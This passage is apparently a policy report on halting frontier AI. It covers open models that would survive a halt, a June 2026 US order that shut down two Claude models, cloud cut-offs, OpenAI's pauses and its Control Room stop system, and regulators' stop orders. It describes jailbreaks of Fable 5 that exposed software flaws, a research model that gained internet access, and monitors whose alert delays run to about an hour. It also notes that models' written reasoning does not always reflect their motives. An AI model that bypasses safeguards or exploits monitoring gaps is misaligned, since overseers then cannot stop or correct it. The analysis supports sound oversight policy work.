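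Developers might also spread training over many places. Google trained the largest of its first Gemini models across several of its own data centres in 2023, but fast private connections linked them. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 280 times as many parameters as the largest models in Ansari's survey that start-ups trained over ordinary internet connections, although it uses only about 104 billion of them for any one token. These results do not show that scattered small sites could train a successor to Kimi. A single site with a few thousand chips is a more realistic concern, judging by the 12-week calculation for Kimi K2.5. That model scored 148, close to the 150 of OpenAI's GPT-5.

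### What a perfect stop on hosted models would leave

If every developer of a hosted model switched it off on the same day, for its own staff as well as its customers, the best model still running would be about as capable as the best public model of 1 September 2026, by Raschka's measure. If the lags of four to seven months in the other measurements still hold, it would match the best public model of May to August. The shutdown would therefore undo between three and seven months of public progress, plus whatever the companies had built but not released.

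Plenty of hardware would remain even if the five US companies that held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 refused to run any open model. The other 29 per cent is about 6.4 million H100-equivalents, enough for 200,000 copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro at 32 per copy, and each copy could serve many people at once. The real number would be lower, because the owners use these chips for other work, some of the chips are in small clusters, and this estimate ignores memory. But a hundredth of that capacity would still run 2,000 copies.

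If the five companies kept their data centres open, they could run open models on the chips the halt freed. Smaller cloud companies such as Hyperstack already rent out chips that can run these models, so many users could switch to an open model quickly. A government could order cloud companies to stop as well, but it would still have to find the private copies of the models.

The models still running would be weaker in areas where developers had held something back. Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, which lowered its score on the company's own hacking test from 90.5 to 81.0 per cent. The model kept most of its hacking ability, and developers can hold material back in this way only before they publish a model.

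### Whether the remainder defeats a halt

This is a serious gap for someone who wants every dangerous system off, because open models that were near the frontier a few months before the halt would keep running, and these can already do harm. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at about $1,000 per release. Henry Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, told The Next Web for *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". On this view, whoever controls a chokepoint would have to act before dangerous abilities reached open models, which by the measurements above allows only a few months.

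The opposite reading is that the greatest danger comes from abilities no public model has yet. The strongest systems are hosted or unreleased, so stopping them would prevent the next jump in ability even if older models kept running. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. AISI describes this lag as time to prepare, when defenders can use the best hosted models before others get similar abilities without safeguards. Some people also see the open models that would keep running as useful. Clem Delangue, head of Hugging Face, a website that distributes many open models, argues that a system that stops one attack can help fend off millions more. Papadatos considers that overstated because attackers adapt faster than organisations such as hospitals can.

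Which reading is right depends partly on the danger. A halt at the frontier would come too late to stop criminals from using AI to break into computers, because open models can already help them. It could be enough against a system capable of escaping human control, if no open model is close to that level. Evaluators could check how close open models are by giving the best of them the same tests of dangerous abilities as unreleased hosted models, with equal effort to get the most out of each. AISI thinks its own tests slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to draw out their abilities. Tests that developers had never seen would show whether the lag is nearer three months or eighteen.

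It would be just as important to know how fast open models would improve without frontier models to learn from. If their developers carried on at the recent pace, they would match today's hosted models within about half a year, and the halt would have gained little more time than that. If they slowed sharply, stopping a handful of companies would hold back nearly everyone. To help settle this, researchers could train two similar models, one with outputs from hosted models and one without, and compare how much computing power each needed to reach the same score.

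## Case report: the worldwide shutdown of two Claude models in June 2026

A government can stop a hosted model without touching any chips by ordering the developer to stop serving it. The US Commerce Department came close to doing this on 12 June 2026, when it told Anthropic to keep two Claude models from all foreign nationals. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department's letter would have allowed Americans to keep using both models.

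### From launch to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems.

A week earlier, President Trump had issued an executive order that invited developers to show the government their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly created no licensing requirement. Anthropic gave the government an early look at its new model, according to *License to model* (2026) by the law firm HSF Kramer.

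*US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 10 June a well-known figure claimed on X to have jailbroken Fable 5, meaning bypassed its safeguards. The government also learned of a report in which Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities.

The department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic gave these people access without a licence, as Bloomberg reported in *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). According to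 HSF Kramer, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Late that night Anthropic announced that it had cut off every customer.

The order also covered foreigners living in the United States, so blocking internet addresses in other countries would not have been enough. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

### The legal basis

The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence for particular exports. The letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. The department had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this case as the first time the United States enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

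An early account misidentified the legal basis. Smart AI Trends (2026), a blog, wrote that the directive cited 4E091, a classification for the weights of advanced models that appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* of January 2025. But Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and the lawyers who analysed it list other grounds. The letter also named the models and did not single out their weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a 4E091 classification unlikely, because the Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025. Other lawyers describe the rule as unenforced.

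Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

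Neither ground clearly supports an order this broad. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some reason to worry about foreign intelligence services. But a rule about particular countries does not obviously justify a restriction on every foreigner, and the firm knows of no precedent for one.

Lawyers also doubt that using a hosted model counts as an export, since the user receives answers while the weights stay on the company's servers. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security treated remote use of cloud software as outside its export controls. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend those controls to remote access, which implies that its supporters thought existing law did not cover it.

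The department could reply that foreign users might copy a model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review counters that, for ordinary software, the rules restrict showing a foreigner in the United States a program's source code, which programmers write, but not the object code that computers run, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from the object code. Rozenshtein suggests a narrower argument, that a model's answers could count as controlled technology if they contain information needed for cyberattack tools. That might justify blocking certain answers, but the letter restricted both models entirely.

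No court had resolved these questions when the order ended. Legion, a US company that makes AI tools for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June, and the department lifted the order a week later.

### Why the government acted

Administration officials cited security. One told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos and that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said Anthropic had refused to fix the vulnerability or withdraw the model, according to Rozenshtein. Sacks compared the jailbroken model to a working cyber weapon.

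Anthropic described a much smaller problem, saying the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. It said the vulnerabilities it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. In its statement, Anthropic did not say whether it had refused a request to pause.

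When Anthropic later tested the examples in Amazon's report, several less capable models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same. If these results are right, the order was a false halt, because any dangerous ability it removed was available elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it also reports that researchers at CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, agreed that both the company's old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The government has published no technical evidence to the contrary.

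Some observers suspected that the government was acting on a grudge against Anthropic. The Defense Department had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in February, after it sought limits on military uses of its models, and the two were already in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order and said it vindicated the decision to remove Anthropic from the Pentagon. Rozenshtein also cites reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) found it unclear why the order singled out Anthropic. The choice is consistent with a grudge, but also with the government having received an alarming report about only one company's model.

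On 18 June, four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick to ask for the factual basis for the order, whether open-weight models had the same capability, and what Anthropic would have to do to restore access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, was asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026).

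### How the order ended

The department relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. Fable 5 remained restricted. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but it came back first because the government could choose who used it.

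On 30 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both models. In return, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to restore the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Access to Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

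Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that this blocked the technique from Amazon's report in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also interrupts harmless programming work more often. The company promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models, as well as staff and computing power for joint research.

Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to GovCon Wire. Four weeks earlier, the president's executive order had described government review as voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) notes concerns that the process behind the reversal was opaque. Other developers still have no published standard for when a jailbreak would lead to such an order.

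### What stopped and what kept running

Anthropic cut off its customers within hours of receiving the letter, whereas a halt through expiring chip licences could take up to a month even if the technology existed. The shutdown could happen this quickly because the department could act by private letter and because Anthropic ran the models centrally, so it did not need its users' cooperation.

All of Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, as did all its rivals' models. Tunguz, citing data from the business-payments company Ramp, says that a month after its launch Fable 5 accounted for 6 per cent of the tokens customers bought from Anthropic and 11 per cent of their spending. Those figures date from after the model's return, so they are only a rough guide to June, but they suggest that the order stopped a small part of Anthropic's business. The order stopped Anthropic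 from running the two models, but nothing in the letter, as lawyers describe it, prevented the company from training a successor.

The restrictions lasted 18 days, and Fable 5 returned to users the following day. The restrictions ended because the two sides reached an agreement, not because users had found a way round them. Anthropic still had the weights and could restart the service almost immediately. A mistaken halt of a hosted model is therefore easier to reverse than the closure of a chip factory, but a justified halt also lasts only as long as the government wants it to.

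One government department held this chokepoint. Kessler told the House hearing that the letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. No other agency therefore had a formal opportunity to correct a mistake before the order took effect. An ordinary export licence application, by contrast, also goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments.

### Disruption and switching

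Nobody has published a reliable figure for the harm to users. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, but the model had been available for only three days, so few organisations can have come to depend on it. Legion, a litigant, claimed that losing Fable 5 threatened its survival, according to TechSpot, and had seriously affected its teams in Canada. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported.

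The best available data on switching come from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), published on a personal website, added up the tokens that users sent to each company's models. The shutdown came partway through the second week.

| Week | All traffic (trillion tokens) | Anthropic | GLM (Z.ai, China) | DeepSeek (China) | OpenAI |
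|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 June | 24 | 19.1% | 0% | 28.9% | 3.4% |
| 9–15 June | 29 | 20.7% | 0% | 24.5% | 2.9% |
| 16–22 June | 32 | 17.7% | 4.7% | 25.3% | 4.3% |
| 23–29 June | 32 | 17.6% | 6.7% | 22.1% | 4.5% |

The analysis concludes that GLM models took most of the share Anthropic lost, but the daily figures suggest that their growth owed more to a new release than to the shutdown. On 16 June, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, at about a tenth of Fable 5's price. GLM models handled about 63 billion tokens a day before the order, only 36 to 50 billion on each of the three days after it, and 262 billion on the day Z.ai announced GLM-5.2. The daily figures also contradict the zeros in the table, since 63 billion tokens a day was nearly 2 per cent of all traffic in the first week.

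Anthropic's traffic fell by only about 5 per cent between the week of the launch and the last week of June, from 5.95 to 5.63 trillion tokens. The later figure was still about a fifth higher than in the week before Fable 5 came out. Many customers probably switched to another Claude model or were already using one. The coding company Kilo, in *You Don't Have to Use Fable and Mythos*, reported that the open-weight MiniMax M3 had become the third most popular model among its users on OpenRouter since the shutdown. Yet MiniMax's share of all OpenRouter traffic fell over the same period, from 15.6 to 11.3 per cent.

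OpenRouter's users are mostly developers who can change models easily, so they are not typical AI users. For them, at least, losing the most capable public model did not reduce their total AI use.

### Whether the same method could stop more

The episode shows that one state can make a hosted model unavailable worldwide by writing to one company. Some European politicians called this power a "kill switch". But the worldwide effect depended on a gap in Anthropic's records. According to HSF Kramer, the company has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect customers' citizenship and nationality. If it can reliably sort users by nationality next time, an identical order would cut off only foreigners.

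The department could send similar letters to every US developer. Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had tools to limit the spread of their models if they avoided the voluntary review. This threat may have been one reason OpenAI agreed in late June to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners, as the government had requested. But delaying a new model is much easier than withdrawing models that customers already rely on. Anthropic warned that applying the government's standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers". The government did not try to apply it that widely, and Chinese developers who serve their models from China would have had much less reason to obey.

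The method also would not stop published copies of an open-weight model. If Anthropic had released the weights of Fable 5 on 9 June, the letter three days later could have stopped the company's own service but not the copies.

Anthropic also chose to comply. Days before the letter, it had publicly argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models, and it negotiated instead of suing. A company that resisted could have asked a court to suspend the order, and doubts about the order's legal basis would have given the company a serious case. But a lawsuit might not have ended the restrictions any sooner. When Anthropic sued over the supply-chain designation in March, it waited 17 days for a preliminary injunction, about as long as the June restrictions lasted. A developer willing to risk the penalties could have kept its model running in the meantime, and the government would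 have needed some way to shut down the developer's servers.

The order is also a limited guide to a halt over misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, because the department was worried about people misusing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It could therefore accept better safeguards and a list of trusted users as a solution, but neither would necessarily help if the model itself were the threat. The department's legal argument about foreign military intelligence would also fit that case poorly. Under the June letter, Anthropic's American staff could have kept running both models inside the company, where a system escaping human control might do its first damage.

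## Records of cloud and AI companies switching services off

If a developer ignored an order to stop a model, the company that runs its servers could cut off the developer. Technology companies have cut off customers several times, often because of government sanctions, and AI companies have begun to stop their own systems. Most of these customers lost email, office tools or design software, so their cases are only indirect evidence about AI, but they show how quickly each cut-off took effect and how long it lasted.

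### What a cloud provider can see and stop

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gave the first full account of how governments could regulate AI through the companies that rent out computing power. It proposes that these companies protect AI systems from theft, keep records, verify what customers are doing and enforce the rules. Other industries already do similar work for governments. Airlines must check passengers' identities and sometimes refuse boarding, and banks must watch for illicit money.

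Cloud providers already collect most of the necessary records. They know a customer's name, payment details and internet addresses, which chips the customer rents, and for how many hours. They also track power use and the traffic between machines to spot faults. Customers can falsify a name or an address, but Heim and colleagues consider it very difficult or impossible for them to alter the billing records. Providers usually can't see a customer's code or data, because they design their services to keep these private.

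A provider can use chip-hours to calculate the most training a customer could have done. For example, the 2,000 H100s that could train Kimi K2.5 in 12 weeks would appear on a bill as about 4 million chip-hours. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the customer could have carried out at most about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. A 2023 US executive order told developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and the provider would know from the bill alone that this run was smaller. If a customer split a larger run among several providers, however, each would see only its own part, so Heim and colleagues want providers to report in a standard form that lets regulators combine the figures.

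They also think providers could probably tell large training runs from finished models running at large scale by their power use and network traffic. Customers could disguise their work, but doing so would probably reduce performance.

Suspending an account is "highly feasible", according to Heim and colleagues, and providers do it often. But a provider cannot yet stop a particular model unless it can see the customer's code or data. If a government ordered a provider to stop one dangerous open-weight model, the provider would not know which customers were running it. It could suspend every account doing similar work, but that would cut off many customers who were not running the model. A hosted model is easier to stop because the provider knows which account belongs to the developer, although suspending that account would also stop the developer's other models.

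In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order a year later, but the export rule of November 2026 again makes providers responsible for knowing whom they serve. A provider could cut off every customer without identity checks, which are essential only when a government wants to stop some customers and not others. Heim and colleagues warn that strict rules in one country could drive AI work to countries with weaker ones, so they think the scheme needs many governments to join.

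### How much AI one provider could stop

No company had as much as a third of the world market for cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025. Amazon had 29 per cent, Microsoft 20 per cent and Google 13 per cent, according to the market analysts Synergy Research Group. These shares are only a rough guide to AI because they cover spending on all cloud services, including ordinary websites and databases.

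Five US companies held 71 per cent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. One of them, Meta, mainly uses its chips itself. The owners of the rest include smaller cloud companies, Chinese firms and developers with their own data centres. Some of the smaller cloud companies are growing quickly. CoreWeave's vice-president, Ben Richardson, told British MPs that the company had $55 billion of unfilled orders after the third quarter of 2025 (Business and Trade Committee, *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU*, 2026).

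Some large cloud providers are also leading AI developers. Google, for instance, would have to stop its own models as well as its customers'. Heim and colleagues argue that the rules should cover this internal use, because a company could otherwise avoid them by not calling itself a customer.

### Four cases of customers losing service

| Customer | Who prompted the cut-off | What stopped | How fast | What happened next |
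|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe users in Venezuela, 2019 | US government, through sanctions | Almost all accounts, as planned | Three weeks' notice | A US licence let users keep or regain access |
| Prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, 2025 | US government, through sanctions | One person's Microsoft account | Within about three months | He changed email provider, and the court decided to replace its Microsoft software |
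| Nayara Energy, India, 2025 | European Union, through sanctions | Email, Teams and access to company data | Within ten days | It sued and used an Indian provider until Microsoft restored service |
| Israeli military intelligence unit, 2025 | Microsoft, after press reports | Some cloud storage and AI services | 50 days after the first report | It had already moved its data |

In October 2019 the US software company Adobe told customers in Venezuela that it would deactivate their accounts on 29 October to comply with a US executive order. Adobe's statement exempted only Behance, its website for displaying creative work (PetaPixel, 2019). Some people thought Adobe had read the order too broadly, since it targeted Venezuela's government and not ordinary citizens (Engadget, 2019). The US government then gave Adobe a licence to continue. Adobe promised to restore any lost access within a week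 and gave subscribers 90 free days.

Adobe planned to stop more service than the government may have wanted, much as Anthropic cut off Americans in June 2026 under an order about foreigners. Such overreach causes a false halt that nobody in government chose, but a company has good reason for it when it faces penalties for serving a prohibited customer and none for refusing a permitted one.

The International Criminal Court case is less clear because people disagree about who cut off the chief prosecutor's account. The United States sanctioned the prosecutor, Karim Khan, on 6 February 2025. According to JusticeInfo, the Associated Press reported in May that he had lost access to his Microsoft account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft (2025) said it had been in contact with the court throughout "the process that resulted in the disconnection" of the official, but had never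 suspended its services to the court itself. In February 2026 a Microsoft executive, Hugh Milward, told British MPs that the court had made the decision. The MPs objected that the sanctions had left little choice.

Whoever disconnected Khan, the International Criminal Court then set out to depend less on Microsoft. The court's plan to adopt openDesk, a German open-source office package, became public on 30 October 2025, according to The Stack. *International Criminal Court Drops Microsoft 365 For Open Source openDesk Platform* (Open Source For You, 2025) reports that the change covers about 1,800 workstations. One person could change email provider quickly, but the plan to move the whole organisation became public more than five months after the report about Khan's account.

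Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, came under European sanctions on 18 July 2025. Microsoft soon suspended its services to Nayara, although neither company was European. Nayara said it could not reach its own data or use software it had paid for, according to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025). It turned to the Indian company Rediff for temporary communications, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*. Nayara argued that neither Indian nor US law justified the suspension.

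The Delhi High Court issued a notice to Microsoft on 28 July, and the company restored the services two days later, before the scheduled hearing (WorldECR, 2025). Nayara then withdrew its petition (Thyagarajan, *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*). The refinery had also reduced its output, but *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (Hydrocarbon Processing, 2025) attributes that to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts, so the reduction is not evidence of how losing Microsoft's services affected the refinery.

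Microsoft acted without a government order in the Israeli case. On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, a military surveillance agency, was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft's internal review found evidence supporting parts of the report. Its president, Brad Smith, then told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled a set of services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Dawn reported the decision on 25 September in *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review* (2025).

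The reviewers relied on Microsoft's own financial statements, emails and other business records and did not look at the unit's stored content, according to Jewish News' *Microsoft blocks Israel from accessing Gaza intelligence data on its cloud servers*. Microsoft could identify the customer and its subscriptions but did not inspect its files, which is the limit that Heim and colleagues describe. Seven weeks passed between the first article and the cut-off, which gave the unit time to prepare. It appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the article, and intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud next, according to Guardian reporting that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces.

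These cases became public because the customers were prominent or complained. Cloud companies also suspend fraudsters and spammers, whose accounts may stay closed without anyone reporting it. Cut-offs therefore probably last more often than these four cases suggest. The cases are still a good guide to what happens when the customer is a state agency or a large organisation with lawyers and money, as most leading AI developers would be.

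### AI companies that stopped their own systems

Developers directly control their own models, and OpenAI used that control to pause models several times in 2026. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access to a model trained for long tasks after seeing new kinds of failure during a limited internal trial. After a later security incident involving Hugging Face, OpenAI paused research models that could execute code or use tools with internet access.

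On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It was also holding back its largest planned training run. On 7 August, it had determined that its upcoming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI restarted research jobs one at a time as they met new security standards, and gave priority to safety work. It said the security measures had caused great cost and delays but gave no total.

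The company paused work again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This time it paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. Neither pause halted the models customers were already using.

Rivals did not have to pause too. Days before the August announcement, Anthropic had argued that its own safeguards were strong enough for it to continue, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Without a chokepoint, the weakest-link rule still applied. But the pauses show that a developer will sometimes accept the disadvantage of stopping alone, at least for two weeks, which would be unexpected if competition alone drove the industry.

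OpenAI has since built a central system to make such stops faster. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system tracks the company's research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026) describes how a stop works. Monitoring software sends Control Room the identity of the job to be stopped. When that job next requests output from a model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it does not. This can take up to 35 seconds because the software temporarily stores earlier permissions. OpenAI is trying to remove this delay.

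If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the software refuses every request until Control Room recovers. Control Room therefore defaults to off, like a chip whose licence has expired, and carries the same risk of a false halt. It covers all of OpenAI's frontier research. OpenAI has separate ways to withdraw its customer services, but 凤凰网 does not report how long those take.

Noticing a problem takes much longer than stopping the model. Under the August procedures, OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting suspicious activity, and staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. The whole process can take about an hour, and the 35 seconds for stopping the model are about 1 per cent of that. Monitoring also uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models.

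OpenAI's rule requires staff to pause a job whenever they remain unsure, which accepts some unnecessary halts in order to miss fewer necessary ones. Unnecessary halts are easier to accept for one research job than for a service with millions of users. Staff could still miss a necessary halt if the monitors detect nothing wrong. The monitors rely partly on a model's written reasoning, which does not always describe its motives accurately (Fortune, 2026).

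### What accidental outages cost

Accidental failures of widely used computer systems give some idea of the harm that halting all AI by mistake could do, though no government or company has done so. On 19 July 2024 the US security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand. Six days later the company said more than 97 per cent of its Windows software was running again.

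Parametrix, an insurer that specialises in cloud outages, estimated that the failure cost the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion in direct losses. Parametrix modelled which companies the failure affected and how much each would lose, rather than using the companies' accounts. The estimate leaves out smaller firms, public bodies and people outside the United States. Delta Air Lines put its own loss at about $500 million after cancelling some 7,000 flights, though CrowdStrike disputed how much of that was its fault.

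A fault at Amazon Web Services on 20 October 2025 disrupted its data centres in northern Virginia for about 15 hours. CyberCube, an insurance analytics firm, estimated insured losses of $38 million to $581 million. The range is wide because CyberCube made its estimate before companies had filed their claims. Customers' total losses were probably higher, since many had no insurance against such an outage and policies often exclude the first several hours.

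Some outages have hit competing AI services at the same time. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which handles internet traffic for many websites, interrupted both ChatGPT and Claude for several hours, so users could not rely on switching from one to the other. The fault affected only the connection to the models, which kept running.

These events differ from an AI halt in scope and duration. CrowdStrike's update stopped whole computers, including airline and hospital systems that had nothing to do with AI. A halt limited to AI would spare most of those systems, but it could last for months. Daily losses might fall as people returned to older methods, or rise as backlogs grew, and outages of a few hours or days are too short to show which.

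The CrowdStrike figure still gives a sense of scale. If a false halt cost $5.4 billion, and danger and safety were equally likely, a single veto would do better than a majority vote in the five-party example only if a missed halt cost at least about $100 billion. A serious AI catastrophe could easily cost more than that, though an incident like the one at Hugging Face probably would not.

Repair time matters as much as money. Anthropic brought back Fable 5 within a day of getting permission, but after the CrowdStrike failure, restoring service took about a hundred times as long as withdrawing the update. A false halt would be much easier to reverse if the holder only refused requests, as Control Room does, than if the halt left equipment that somebody had to repair or restart by hand.

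### When customers can go elsewhere

Microsoft could cut off its own services, but it could not stop Unit 8200 from moving its data or Khan from opening another email account. People rarely change cloud providers normally, but these customers switched within days or weeks once they lost service or expected to lose it.

A customer could easily move a finished AI model to another provider. The weights of Kimi K3 take up 1.56 terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second could carry in about 21 minutes. The customer would then need a few dozen H100s, which a small company such as Hyperstack can supply. A single provider that refused to run an open-weight model would therefore delay a determined customer by days at most.

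Large training runs are much harder to move because they need thousands of chips in one place. CoreWeave's Richardson said people in the business call the demand for computing power "violent", and the company's unfilled orders suggest that a new customer might have to wait a long time. A provider that suspended a developer in the middle of a large training run could therefore delay the run by months, but only if the developer had no other supplier. Some developers have several. Anthropic, for example, has partnerships with Amazon and Google.

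A provider acting alone would also lose business to competitors that carried on. Milward told the MPs that Microsoft would not survive for long if it willingly cut off its customers. Fortune reports that the company has promised to fight any government order to suspend its European cloud operations, in court if necessary. Microsoft did act against the Israeli unit under public pressure, but it disabled only some of the ministry's services. This suggests that a cloud company will give up a small part of a customer's business over a clear breach of its terms. A halt would require it to give up one of its largest sources of growth because of a danger that its competitors might not accept.

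If the largest providers refused service together, a developer would have far fewer places to find thousands of chips. The five US companies could stop most large training runs this way within hours. They would need a shared reason to act at the same time, most likely a government order.

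## Laws and rulings: how far a regulator's stop order reaches

A government order telling the large cloud companies to refuse service would bind only the companies that the government could punish. Orders against AI developers have the same limit. A regulator with power over one market can make a system unavailable there, but the developer can keep serving everyone else. To stop a hosted model everywhere, a regulator has to get the developer to shut it down for all users.

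### Two routes to worldwide reach

One way to enforce a stop order is through jurisdiction over the developer. If a company has offices, staff, bank accounts or servers in a country, the courts there can fine it, seize its property or prosecute its managers. The company then has to obey the order even when it affects customers abroad. The United States has this power over OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and China has it over DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

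The other way a stop order can reach beyond one market is if the developer can't easily separate that market from the rest of its business. In June 2026 Anthropic could not tell foreign users from Americans, so it switched two models off for everyone. Separating users by location is much easier, because a service can estimate a user's country from their internet address.

A regulator's order can also reach beyond its own market if serving that market separately would cost too much, but this applies more to orders to change a model than to orders to stop it. Suppose a fifth of a model's revenue comes from the European Union (EU), and a regulator there orders the developer to withdraw it. Blocking European users would cost the developer that fifth, while a worldwide shutdown would cost it all the revenue, so the developer would block only the European users. If the regulator instead ordered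 a change to the model, the developer would have to pay for a separate European version or make the change for everyone, and changing it for everyone might be cheaper.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 the president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The order relied on Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which lets a national regulator limit or ban a company's use of personal data. A chatbot cannot answer people without processing what they type, so a ban on processing amounts to a ban on the service. In response, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for users in Italy and offered to cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

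The president issued the order alone, under an internal rule for urgent cases. Garante privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) records that the authority's panel ratified the order on 8 April, nine days later. By then the panel had met OpenAI's managers by videoconference.

On 11 April the Garante set nine conditions, seven of which OpenAI had to meet by the end of the month. The company had to publish a notice on how it used personal data and stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data. It also had to let people object to that use, let them correct false statements about themselves, and ask Italian users their age. The Garante promised that the service could return once OpenAI had done this (Garante privacy, *ChatGPT*, 2023). OpenAI reopened ChatGPT in Italy on 28 April, 29 days after the order.

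ChatGPT kept running in other countries throughout. The remedies were also mostly local, since the Garante required OpenAI to offer most of the new tools "at least" to people connecting from Italy. The privacy notice reached further because OpenAI had to publish it on its website.

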